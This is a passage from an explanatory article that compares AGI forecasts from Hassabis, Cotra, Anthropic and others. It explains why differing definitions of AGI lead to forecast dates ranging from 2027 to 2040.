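| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 to 2029 |
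| Ajeya Cotra (2022) | AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast | Median of about 2040 |

Anthropic's date comes from policy recommendations it made in March 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is sceptical of that date, and reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark still held a similar view in September 2025. Hassabis's date comes from The Free Press Journal, which reported in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years.

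Anthropic's definition of AGI sounds the most demanding but has the earliest forecast date. One reason is that it covers only the subjects AI is best at, while Hassabis's covers every ability, including the weakest. Because AI's abilities are very uneven, it can meet Anthropic's definition years before it meets Hassabis's. AI already meets Anthropic's description in mathematics. Biology is harder to judge, because a prize-winning biologist also needs experiments to succeed, and Anthropic has not named a test that would settle whether its forecast came true.

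Cotra's definition depends on the economy, so it includes every delay between AI gaining an ability and people using it. Hassabis's definition depends on AI's weakest skill, and METR's chart gives no date for that. That skill might be using a computer by sight, which AI does far worse than software work, or learning a new job from experience, which nobody has plotted. A definition that covered physical work would also require robots that can learn a task as quickly as a teenager learns to drive.
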